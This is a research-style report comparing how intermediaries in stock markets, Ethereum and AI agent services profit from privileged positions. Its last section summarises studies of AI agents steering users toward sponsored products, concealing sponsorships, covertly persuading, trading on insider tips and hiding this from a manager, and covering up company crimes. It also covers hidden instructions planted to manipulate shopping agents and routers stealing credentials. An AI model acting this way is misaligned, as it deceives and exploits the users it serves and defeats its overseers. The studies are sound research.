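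Robinhood charged no commission, while its rivals charged about $5 per order. But its own analysis in 2019 found that customers would do better elsewhere on most orders of more than 100 shares, because the worse prices cost them more than they saved in commissions. On orders of more than 500 shares, they lost over $15 on average compared with competing brokers. The SEC calculated that customers lost $34.1 million in total on certain orders, even after subtracting the commissions they saved. Customers who placed small orders may still have saved money.

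The payments themselves were legal, but Robinhood was found to have misled customers about them and failed to check properly that customers were getting good prices. It paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Payments for order flow have since grown. Global Trading's *Payments for US retail flow reach record high* gives a total of $1.19 billion for the first quarter of 2025, a record at the time. Investment Executive reports that the rating agency Moody's counted $3 billion in payments for options orders and at least $1.2 billion for share orders in 2025. Together, these payments were roughly ten times what Ethereum's builders were paying proposers each year. Chmiel (2026), in *Remember Robinhood's $65 Million PFOF Fine*, reports that options payments alone passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Robinhood has introduced accounts for AI agents, but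 the filings cannot show how much of the increase came from those accounts.

### Identical orders, different prices

In an experiment published in 2025, Schwarz and colleagues tested whether these payments lead to worse prices. They opened six accounts at five brokers and placed 85,000 market orders, worth $16 million in total, between December 2021 and June 2022. The accounts received the same orders at the same time, mostly for about $100 of stock. The researchers sold each purchase about half an hour later and subtracted the change in the midpoint over that time to isolate the cost of trading.

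| Account | Payment to the broker (cents per share) | Price improvement (% of the spread) | Cost of buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.10 | 47% | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.18 | 36% | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | None | 36% | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.22 | 27% | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | Amount not given | 20% | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | None | 19% | 0.46% |

A price improvement of 50% would mean trading at the midpoint, at no cost. The broker for the most expensive account received no payments for its orders and charged a commission on top of the cost shown, while the broker for the cheapest account did receive payments. The payments were also far too small to explain the differences between accounts, since average price improvement ranged from about 3 to 8 cents a share.

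Much of the variation arose because the same market maker gave different brokers' customers different prices for identical orders. Schwarz and colleagues suspect that market makers base prices on how risky each broker's orders usually are, but their evidence is only suggestive.

The experiment is consistent with the SEC's findings about Robinhood, because it covered a later period and deliberately included many thinly traded stocks, which have wide spreads. On a heavily traded stock with a one-cent spread, the market maker earns at most half a cent a share, and a payment of 0.2 cents would take 40% of that maximum.

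Payments also seem to matter more for options, which bring in most of the money. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, quotes a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that payments are a primary driver of price differences between brokers, but questions whether the market orders they studied are typical of options trading.

### Do customers benefit from these payments?

Defenders of the payments argue that customers trade without commission and get better prices than on an exchange. This argument is strong for small investors, because buying and selling $100 of stock through the most expensive account in the experiment cost about 46 cents before commission, while two $5 commissions would have added $10.

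Critics say the exchange price is an easy benchmark to beat. The official best price generally ignores orders for fewer than 100 shares, even when they offer a better price. Exchange prices may also be worse because market makers have already filled the safest orders off-exchange. Citadel, now one of the largest buyers of customer orders, told the SEC in 2004 that paying brokers for orders "creates serious conflicts of interest and should be banned".

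The evidence is better for another complaint, that brokers don't make market makers compete hard enough. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Is Minding the Store* that some market makers consistently gave a broker's customers worse prices than others, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing market makers by past performance lowered trading costs by 34%. When a new market maker entered, the existing ones cut customers' costs by 14%. These results suggest that, at least for shares, customers would gain more from brokers comparing prices than from a ban on payments alone.

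As of 2026, US rules still allow payment for order flow. Brokers must disclose the payments in quarterly reports and must not let them interfere with best execution, the duty to seek the best terms reasonably available to the customer. In December 2022 the SEC proposed making market makers compete for most retail orders in brief auctions. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Payment for order flow*.

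Regulation (EU) 2024/791, in force since March 2024, bans investment firms in the European Union from accepting such payments for retail clients' orders. Member states where firms already accepted them could exempt those firms until 30 June 2026, so the ban now applies throughout the EU.

### Racing to an outdated price

Market makers on a stock exchange post prices at which they will trade. When news or a price change elsewhere makes one of these prices outdated, the market maker tries to cancel it before other firms can trade at it. This is the same business as cross-venue arbitrage, but the race usually lasts five to ten millionths of a second.

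*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses message data from the London Stock Exchange to identify races, in which several firms try to act on the same price at almost the same time and some succeed while others fail. The message data include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary exchange data show only completed trades and open orders, so they do not show who lost a race.

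"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" studied races, in which trading firms compete to trade at an outdated price before it changes. It found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the 100 large companies in the FTSE 100 index. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest possible price change. Total race profits were roughly 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of all trading volume, or 50 cents for every $10,000 traded.

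Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races, for example by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this figure from London to exchanges with different rules and participants, so only its order of magnitude is reliable.

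The firms' gains were about 2.5 basis points of the volume traded in the races alone. The searchers that Wu and colleagues studied earned about 10 basis points on their cross-venue trades. The comparison is rough, but the longer wait between trades on Ethereum could help explain the difference, because it gives prices more time to drift apart.

### How regulation limits the gains and hides them

A US stockbroker needs a licence, owes duties to clients, must keep records and can face lawsuits, while an Ethereum validator needs only a deposit. US rules also limit what a market maker can take from a retail order by generally requiring it to match or beat the best price on the exchanges. In the example above, it could charge at most $5 over the midpoint on shares worth about $25,900, or 0.02%, compared with the 2% that the sandwich victim lost in the first worked example.

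Records help regulators reconstruct abuses once they start looking. At the NYSE, a specialist needed two keystrokes to pair two customers and several more to trade between them, which undermined the firms' claims that the trades were accidental. But the records are mostly private. Anyone can look up a sandwich on Ethereum within minutes, while the specialists' customers could not see the orders that should have matched their own. Schwarz and colleagues had to place thousands of orders themselves because public reports on execution quality do not show how a market maker treats different brokers.

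Estimates of illegal gains in traditional finance therefore cover only the cases that somebody uncovered and proved, which makes them lower bounds. The totals from Ethereum's ledger are also lower bounds, because the rules for identifying sandwiches miss some of them, but a researcher can improve those rules and run them again on old blocks. Outsiders have no comparable way to search traditional markets for more cases like HSBC's.

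### Small gains and large ones

Payment for order flow and speed races each involve billions of dollars a year, while the three front-running cases add up to about $343 million over many years. This comparison favours the steady, legal gains because their totals cover the whole market, and the front-running total covers only a few illegal schemes that failed. Payment for order flow is also partly a price for a service, so it does not measure harm to customers.

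In the front-running cases, the specialists' small gains added up to more than Morgan Stanley made on 28 large blocks, and over three times what HSBC made on two very large orders. So frequent small abuses can be worth as much as rare large ones, although three cases are too few to tell which is more common. On Ethereum, by contrast, the top 1% of blocks brought in at least 28% of one week's payments.

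Punishment was slow even for large gains, which may be easier to notice. Cairn questioned the price soon after its trade, but prosecutors took more than four and a half years to charge anyone. The specialists' customers, who lost a few cents a share, had much less reason to complain. By dismissing small losses, the exchange effectively told specialists how much they could take from each order without much risk.

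## How much does the position's worth depend on the rules?

Stockbrokers and Ethereum's builders differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their gains comes from the rules. Comparing blockchains is more informative, because they run similar exchanges under different rules about who sees orders and who trades first. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counts sandwiches on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, including only those that targeted orders some rule or private route was supposed to protect.

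| Network | Protection | Sandwiches | Attackers' gross profit | Share of it paid in fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Private routes to builders | 30,607 | $622,358 | 59% |
| Tron | First come, first served | 38,567 | $901,069 | 29% |
| Base | One operator with a hidden queue | 1,889 | $3,031 | 20% |
| Arbitrum | One operator with a hidden queue | 0 | None | None |
| Solana | Orders go straight to upcoming block producers | 28.0 million | $383.4 million | 10% |
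| Monad | Orders go straight to upcoming block producers | 0 | None | None |

The networks differ in size and in what people trade on them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. A count of zero means only that no bot made at least 100 sandwich attacks. Results differ greatly between Base and Arbitrum, and between Solana and Monad, although the networks in each pair have much the same protection. Monad has existed only since November 2025, so attackers may not have started targeting it yet. On Base, one bot was active during a software fault that leaked pending orders, and others attacked traders so predictable that the bots didn't need to see their orders in advance.

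### First come, first served

The simplest way to stop someone from selling places in the queue is to process transactions in the order they arrive. Tron does this and claims to prevent about 98% of front-running, even though its mempool is public.

A bot on Tron can still read an order and try to get its own purchase to the block producer first, but it has little control over where its trades land. The typical purchase came 13 transactions before the victim's order and the typical sale 23 after it, whereas the trades in a sandwich attack in Ethereum's public mempool are usually right next to the victim's order. Even so, 95% of the attacks on Tron made money before fees.

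Tron's attackers also kept 71% of their gross profit, while searchers who sandwich on Ethereum usually pay builders 90% to 95% of theirs. But speed also costs money, and the ledger doesn't record that spending. Suppose two equally fast searchers race for the 24 USDC arbitrage from the earlier example. Each wins half the time, so each can spend up to 12 USDC per race on being faster without losing money on average. That money goes to whoever rents out the best-placed servers, whereas in an auction most of it would go to the builder and the proposer.

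Searchers can also send many copies of the same order, hoping that one gets through early. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) cites a study of first-come-first-served rollups, which found that duplicate orders mattered more than bidding and that more than 80% of failed transactions were swaps. Arbitrum's Timeboost turned part of this race back into an auction.

Stock markets went through the same thing earlier. Budish, Cramton and Shim's *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) examined price gaps between two investments that track the S&P 500 share index. As traders got much faster, the median gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per trade hardly changed.

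### One price for a whole batch

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect sealed orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then fill them at the single price where supply meets demand.

A sandwich cannot work within such a batch. In the first worked example, the attacker bought 10.293 ETH and sold it at a higher price. If both trades were in the same batch, they would execute at the same price and the attacker would gain nothing.

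Batching also changes who profits from outdated prices. Suppose a market maker offers 1 ETH at 2,000 USDC just as the price elsewhere jumps to 2,020. In continuous trading, the fastest buyer pays 2,000 and gains 20 USDC. In a batch, everyone who noticed the jump in time can bid, and competition pushes the price towards 2,020, so the market maker keeps most of the 20 USDC.

Speed still helps if news arrives just before the batch closes. With batches of a tenth of a second, a lead of five millionths of a second over its rivals would help a firm only one 20,000th of the time. The orders have to stay sealed, because someone who could read them could add an order that shifts the common price.

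Ethereum's blocks resemble batches, but the trades within a block execute one after another at different prices, so their sequence is still valuable.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races would cut trading costs by 17%, but their prediction comes from a market that still trades continuously. CoW Protocol is the best-known working batch auction on Ethereum. Its users sign orders that state the worst price they will accept, and specialists called solvers compete to fill them. Everyone who trades the same pair of tokens in a batch gets the same price, and solvers can match buyers directly with sellers.

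If no order matches, the solver usually has to trade in ordinary pools, where the common price offers no protection. Solvers also hold a privileged position, because they see the orders and choose how to fill them. Under CoW's rules, the winning solver earns more the further its solution beats the runner-up's, so an unusually skilled solver can keep more of the value.

### Private routes and refunds

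Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed that 2,932 sandwich attacks on Ethereum in November and December 2024 caught privately routed orders, despite the protection those routes were supposed to give. The victims lost $409,237 and the attackers made $293,786. There were 117,581 confirmed sandwich attacks on public orders in the same two months.

Their counts imply that attackers sandwiched about 3.4% of public swaps and 0.04% of private ones. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of private routing, since many private swaps come from professional traders who are hard to sandwich. But it is so large that private routes must prevent most attacks.

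Mancino and Rezzoli call their figures lower bounds, although one likely error would make them too high. They would have counted any public order missing from the mempool records as private. On the other hand, they used stricter rules than the service that supplied their data, and confirmed only 3,126 of the 19,813 private orders it had labelled as victims.

About 37% of victims started using private routes within 60 days of their first sandwich attack, rising to 54% after a seventh. Some would have switched anyway, as the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% in the three months after November 2024.

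Some private routes also pay users a refund. In the first worked example, the user's purchase left an arbitrage worth 4,762 USDC to whoever traded next. An order-flow auction shows the user's order to searchers, who bid for the right to make the arbitrage trade, and returns part of the winning bid to the user. If the winning bid were 80% of the arbitrage's value and the user received all of it, the refund would be about 3,810 USDC. The auction is supposed to reject any bid that involves front-running.

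Searchers need some information about an order before they can bid on it, and that information can leak. Heimbach and colleagues attribute the 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders to seven bots that one entity probably controls. No builder's blocks stood out for these attacks, so the information probably leaked before the orders reached builders. About 63% of the victims' orders had appeared in at least one auction.

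They suggest two ways this could have happened.

1. Two auctions, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, each hide part of the information. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys, and MEV-Share identifies each order only by a scrambled code. A searcher can scramble MEVBlocker's codes in the same way and look for matches. A match reveals that the order is real and lets the searcher combine what the two auctions disclose.
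2. A third auction, Blink, shows approved searchers the whole order and relies on them not to misuse it. Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to an auction, 62% had been through Blink.

This doesn't prove that the auctions were the source, because one would also need to know how many private orders went through the same auctions unharmed.

Many of these users had little prospect of a refund anyway, so they may have gained nothing by exposing their orders. Heimbach and colleagues found that for 62% of the victims whose trades they could test, no profitable arbitrage was possible afterwards, often because only one pool traded the token.

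The losses on Solana were far larger. Early in the period, a small group of validators produced a disproportionate share of the blocks containing sandwich attacks. From 2025 the victims were mostly users of particular trading applications, which suggests that the leaks had moved there. Attacks fell from about 41,000 a day in 2024 to 21,000 a day after the last wave of validator delistings in October 2025, though changes in trading volume may explain part of the fall.

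### Encrypted orders

An encrypted mempool would hide orders from builders as well. Users would encrypt their orders, builders would fix the sequence without being able to read them, and a group of keyholders would then release the key. As long as the keyholders wait until the sequence is fixed, this prevents ordinary front-running, though not arbitrage after the trade. If decrypting an order takes seven of ten keyholders, any seven could collude to read it early, so the keyholders would hold the privileged position instead.

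Ethereum's protocol does not include an encrypted mempool. A draft proposal, EIP-8105, would add one, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) do not list it among the main features of the next upgrade, Glamsterdam.

### Replacing the relay

Enshrined proposer-builder separation (EIP-7732) moves the auction for blocks into Ethereum's own rules. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work.

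1. Builders deposit ETH and send proposers their bids and headers.
2. At the start of the slot, the proposer publishes the header it has chosen. The protocol takes the bid from the builder's deposit, whether or not the builder delivers the block.
3. After other validators have voted on the proposer's choice, the builder publishes the transactions.
4. A committee of validators votes on whether everything arrived on time. If it didn't, the slot stays empty and none of the transactions take effect.

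With this change, nobody has to trust a relay to keep the block secret or deliver it, so the mistake that allowed the April 2023 theft could not happen in the same way. But the builder still sees the orders and chooses their sequence, so the change doesn't directly reduce what the builder can extract from users.

*Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which this separation made profits much more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one party takes everything, rose from 0.17 to 0.84. Proposers received 95.4% of the value of blocks. However, the simulation's baseline is validators that build their own blocks, and more than 90% of Ethereum's blocks already come from MEV-Boost auctions, so most of the simulated change has probably happened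 already.

EIP-7732 also wouldn't stop searchers from sending valuable orders to only one builder. To address this, Zhang and colleagues propose Boost+, in which builders would submit algorithms instead of finished blocks. Secure hardware would run every algorithm on the same pool of orders and prevent the algorithms from leaking them. The winning builder would earn only the amount by which its block beat the second-best, and orders that didn't conflict with any others would pay nothing. In tests on past data, Zhang and colleagues' basic algorithm produced the best block 53% of the time. Under Boost+, users would depend on the hardware, which the analysis assumes is secure.

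EIP-7732, part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, has been running on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, since 6 October 2026. In October, developers postponed its launch on a second test network, Hoodi, because of concerns about a different part of the upgrade. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that security reviews found roughly 200 issues, none of them critical. The main network still has no launch date, so all estimates of EIP-7732's effect on real profits come from models or older blocks.

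### The free option

EIP-7732 would also give builders a new advantage. A builder that has won the auction could wait to see how prices move and then decide whether to deliver the block.

Suppose a builder's block contains 100 USDC in payments from other people and the builder's own purchase of 50 ETH at an average of 2,010 USDC. The price on Binance is 2,020, so the purchase is worth 500 USDC to the builder. A few seconds later, the price drops to 1,990. The purchase would now lose 1,000 USDC, so delivering the block would cost the builder 900 USDC overall. If the builder withholds part of the block, the purchase never happens, but the builder still has to pay its bid.

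The builder could delay its decision by holding back a blob, a package of data for rollups that has a later deadline than the transactions. In the design that Mazorra and colleagues studied, the blob deadline is ten seconds into the slot. Blobs took about two seconds to spread through the network, so the builder would have about eight seconds to watch prices.

A test on about 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 used Binance's prices to work out when a builder would have gained by withholding. This happened in 0.82% of blocks on average, and in as many as 6% on the most volatile days. The median value of the option to withhold was 0.84 ETH a day, but on some days it exceeded 40 ETH.

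These figures may be too low, because the builders in the sample did not have the option and so did not plan around it. In the simplest version of the model, a builder should buy ETH even when the pool's price is correct. The best amount is

purchase = 0.61 × σ × L

where σ is the volatility over the waiting period and L is the value of the ETH in the pool. If the block contained nothing else of value and the pool charged no fee, the builder would withhold it about 73% of the time and keep only the winning bets. The pool's liquidity providers would bear the losses. Real blocks contain other payments that the builder would lose by withholding, which is why the measured rates are so much lower.

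The estimates could also be too high. Some of the price moves on Binance may have come from the searchers' own hedging. And when a block is empty, its transactions wait for the next block, which makes that block more valuable to deliver. Allowing for this reduces the average from 0.82% to 0.3%.

The developers could shorten the waiting period or charge builders for withholding. Cutting the period from eight seconds to four would more than halve the number of blocks worth withholding, but leave less time to distribute data. A penalty of 0.075 ETH would reduce the number of such blocks by about 75%, while a penalty of 0.5 ETH would reduce it by only 87%. A fixed penalty mostly prevents the small, frequent cases and does less to prevent the rare ones that involve a lot of money.

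Mazorra and colleagues also point out that better protection for users could make the problem worse. If encrypted mempools or better exchanges reduced the other value in a block, the builder would lose less by withholding the block.

### Does extraction disappear or move?

Some sandwiching does disappear rather than move to private orders. If private sandwiches had replaced public ones, the specialist bots on Ethereum should have made millions. They made $254,566 after fees in three years, while sandwich bots paid $7.89 million in fees on their closing trades in October 2024 alone. Other attackers also caught private orders, but the amounts Mancino and Rezzoli found are small by comparison too. Arbitrum's record also suggests that good design can remove most sandwiching, although this depends on an operator that doesn't abuse its position.

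The evidence for the opposite view is strongest where a rule restricts who can see orders but does not remove the opportunity to profit from them. Heimbach and colleagues compared two groups of private orders from blocks that Ethereum's network had discarded. Some later appeared in the public mempool, where any searcher could find them, while others were visible only to bots that monitored discarded blocks.

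| Where bots could see the order | Sandwiches | Gross profit | Share paid in fees | Median net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded block and public mempool | 586 | $119,176 | 76% | $0.01 |
| Discarded block only | 592 | $160,672 | 11% | $37.31 |

The table covers fewer than half of these attacks, because the fees for the rest were hard to separate. But the groups have almost equal numbers of attacks and differ mainly in how many bots could compete for each order. With little competition, attackers kept nearly all of the profit. Hiding orders from most traders can therefore reduce users' total losses while making it more valuable for the few who still see them early to do so.

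Batch auctions remove the profit from sandwich attacks, even for someone who knows the victim's order, because every trade in a batch gets the same price. They can't remove the value of knowing about a price change before everyone else, and the free option would be valuable for the same reason.

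## Which AI agents hold a comparable position, and how far does the comparison hold?

An AI agent that acts for many people may decide whose request goes first, or learn what a buyer will pay before the seller does. Three kinds of agent hold positions most like the privileged ones on a blockchain. Schedulers allocate computing time or places in a queue, routers choose which model, tool or supplier gets a request, and brokers buy, sell or negotiate for a user.

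### Schedulers, routers and brokers

A scheduler sees every waiting job and decides the order, much as a builder does. Suppose ten jobs are waiting for one machine, each takes an hour, and every hour of delay costs a job's owner $50. The owner of the last job would pay up to $450 to go first. The other nine owners would each wait an hour longer and lose $450 in total, so the scheduler could collect $450 without creating any value.

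If the last job were urgent and delay cost its owner $200 an hour, moving it to the front would save its owner $1,800 and cost the others only $450. So selling priority can be useful, and the dispute is then over who gets the money. A scheduler could also profit from early information. If it detected that a client was about to need a lot of capacity, its operator could buy that capacity first and resell it.

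A router sits between a user's agent and the companies that supply the agent's AI models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the common kind, which gives software access to many models through one connection. The router chooses an account with a model provider, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage for billing. Meanwhile, it holds the whole exchange in readable form, including the output of any tools the agent uses.

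Providers would pay a router to send them more traffic. A dishonest router operator could also copy passwords, alter the commands a model sends back, or bill for an expensive model and use a cheap one. If a provider charges $10 for work that a reseller sells for $6, the reseller loses $4 on every honest sale unless it has a cheaper source. It makes $5 if it substitutes a model that costs $1.

A broker learns the user's budget, deadline and preferences, and usually decides which offers the user sees. Sellers would pay for a recommendation, for a better place on the list or to learn the most the user will spend. The broker's operator could also buy the last ticket on a flight and resell it to the user at a higher price, which is close to front-running.

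### A shopping agent with 10,000 purchases a day

Suppose a shopping agent handles 10,000 purchases a day at $100 each and has learned that its users would pay 5% more. Sellers could charge an extra $5 per purchase, so knowing this is worth up to $50,000 a day to them. The calculation is similar for a sandwich attack, where the attacker's best gain is roughly the victim's slippage tolerance times the size of the order.

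Sellers could collect the full amount only if each could charge these buyers a higher price without losing the sale. If an honest rival still offers the product at $100, the agent also has to keep that offer off the list or talk the user out of it. Knowing what buyers would pay is therefore worth much less without some control over what they see.

The $50,000 is a potential value, and how much of it someone could take depends on how much would go unnoticed. Suppose the prices of comparable products vary by about $10 around a fair price that the checker knows. The average price of n purchases is then uncertain by about $10/√n, and an average overcharge starts to stand out at twice that.

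| Share of the $5 taken | Average overcharge | Gain per day | Gain per year | Purchases needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.05 | $500 | $182,500 | 160,000 |
| 10% | $0.50 | $5,000 | $1.8 million | 1,600 |
| 25% | $1.25 | $12,500 | $4.6 million | 256 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $25,000 | $9.1 million | 64 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $50,000 | $18.3 million | 16 |

A customer who makes 50 purchases a year through an AI agent would need 32 years to detect an average overcharge of 50 cents. The company that runs the agent could detect it from about four hours of records, and even a five-cent overcharge from 16 days of records. But that company may be the one profiting from the overcharge. An outside auditor would need the company's records and a good estimate of the fair price, which is harder to get.

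### Agents that others exploit

Much of the research on shopping agents is about sellers or marketplaces taking advantage of the agent. The user loses money in these cases, but the agent hasn't misused its position.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for invented customers, and other AI agents represent the businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

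All of the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third offers when hiring contractors, a ratio of 4.5. Being first in the search results mattered much less to the leading models, which chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of their order.

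Even in this mildest case, moving from third to first raises a seller's chance of a sale by 46.7 percentage points, which is worth $4.67 per request if the seller earns $10 on each sale. The marketplace carries the messages, so it could sell this advantage by briefly delaying rivals' offers. If it did, the user would get a worse deal even if the shopping assistant were entirely honest.

However, the high ratios are weak evidence of how much users lose. If several offers are equally good, the user loses nothing when the agent takes the first one. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such advantages in money instead. They showed models pairs of matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the value of the advantage.

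When two identical products had the same price, every model nearly always chose the one listed first. But for models that were highly sensitive to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models that hardly reacted to price. For the $100 purchases above, 3.2% would be at most $32,000 a day and 14% would be $140,000. The test covered the order of a list rather than the order in which offers arrive, so it doesn't directly give a dollar value for the Microsoft result. It suggests an agent can choose the first option almost every time and still switch to another for a small discount.

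Sellers can also influence agents with a single sentence. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of headphones to GPT-4o, while "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, even though GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity claim 95% of the time at equal prices. Such claims may be true and useful to the buyer, so only part of the influence these percentages measure may be harmful. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and GPT-4o is more than two years old.

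The value of a position can also change when a developer updates the model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed three models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows and shuffled the products, prices, ratings and labels at random. All three favoured the top row, though an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row. They estimated that GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to choose a product at the top left as an identical one at the bottom right, while the other two models preferred different columns. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

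*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and found that they often reacted to ratings, prices and similar cues three to ten times as strongly as people did. Some of this sensitivity may be what users want, since a strong preference for highly rated products isn't necessarily a mistake.

Better models resist outright manipulation more successfully. When businesses in the Microsoft market hid instructions to the agents in their business descriptions, they often captured all the payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted the first offer every time, so a model that resists manipulation doesn't necessarily shop carefully.

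### Agents that exploit their users

In Wu, Liu and colleagues' *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), the agent works against the user. The researchers set up a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned a commission from certain airlines and instructed it that it could, but did not have to, favour them. The assistant chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

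Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This resembles the shopping example, because the assistant inferred from a customer's circumstances who could afford to pay more. Even a rich customer gets nothing for the extra money, though one could defend the difference by arguing that an expensive ticket does them less harm.

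In a related test, the customer asked for a particular flight and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. They almost never lied about it, but they concealed the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

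| How the reader shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | about 10% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The figures of 12% and 10% are approximate because they come from dividing two other results in the paper. Placement alone had little effect on people's choices, but persuasion had a large one. Covert persuasion moved almost a fifth of readers to a sponsored book, yet hardly more of them reported bias than on the search page. A company that watched only for complaints might not notice anything unusual. Labels did not help much, as 55.5% of readers still chose a promoted book when the chatbot persuaded openly, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each one.

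These results give a rough idea of what a shopping agent could take. Covert persuasion added 18.3 percentage points to the search page's rate, which would mean 1,830 more of the 10,000 daily purchases. At $5 each, sellers would gain $9,150 a day, or 18% of the $50,000. Undisguised persuasion would bring in $19,400 a day but attract more suspicion. The sponsored books were no worse than the others and the readers paid nothing for them, so people spending their own money might be harder to persuade.

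Users have at least one simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) to the user's request removed the effect in all twelve, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. The defence depends on the user suspecting a problem.

An audit of the agent's rankings would miss some steering. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that an assistant can rank the best product first and still push the user towards a worse one through its choice of which alternative to display alongside. If the agent makes the purchase itself, this particular distortion disappears, because nobody looks at the comparison.

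The best-known test of an agent that misuses confidential information is a 2023 simulation of a trading firm. As *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises it, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. *When Agents Collude* (2026) extends the scenario to groups of agents and tests a training method meant to reduce their deception. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that some agents covered up crimes for their company when its interests conflicted with the law. These are simulations without real money, and the invented firm would have kept any profit. They are better evidence that models can misuse a position than of how often models would do so at work.

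### What dishonest routers have done

The evidence on routers comes from services that people use. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They sent requests containing planted passwords and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, then watched what happened.

Nine routers (2.1%) inserted malicious code into the models' answers. In another test, 17 used the planted credentials and one emptied the wallet. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions, which suggests that a short test would miss others. These figures are therefore lower bounds for the routers in the sample. But most of the sampled routers were free services of unknown origin, and those run by established companies may be much safer.

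The potential gain went beyond the single wallet. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoys to see who would use them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of a coding agent, and in 401 sessions the agent acted without asking for human approval. A router that altered a command in one of those sessions could probably have had it run on the user's computer.

Other resellers may be profiting by substituting cheaper models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. They checked whether 24 of the models on offer answered in the pattern characteristic of the model advertised, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. They treat this as evidence of substitution but not proof of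 intent, since unreliable equipment could explain some of the differences.

Outsiders can also take over a router's position. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), someone published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely available routing package, in March 2026. These versions collected users' credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

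In all these cases people misused ordinary software, so we can't tell from them whether an AI model would do the same. But the cases show that the position is valuable enough for people to abuse, even when the service is free.

### Who keeps the gain, and does a model want it?

A commission on a flight goes to the booking company. A developer that sells advertising in its own chatbot is also the operator and keeps the advertiser's payment, while a developer that only supplies the model may earn no more than its usual fee. The model has no bank account, so it could benefit only in a looser sense, for instance if it controlled a wallet or could direct computing time to its own tasks.

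Some evidence suggests that today's models do not seek profit for its own sake. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* varied the operator's commission between 1%, 10% and 20% of the ticket price, a difference a human salesperson would surely have noticed. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. For several, the commission had almost no effect, and some were slightly less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when the commission was higher. The result is harder to interpret because some models already recommended that flight so often that they had little room to go higher.

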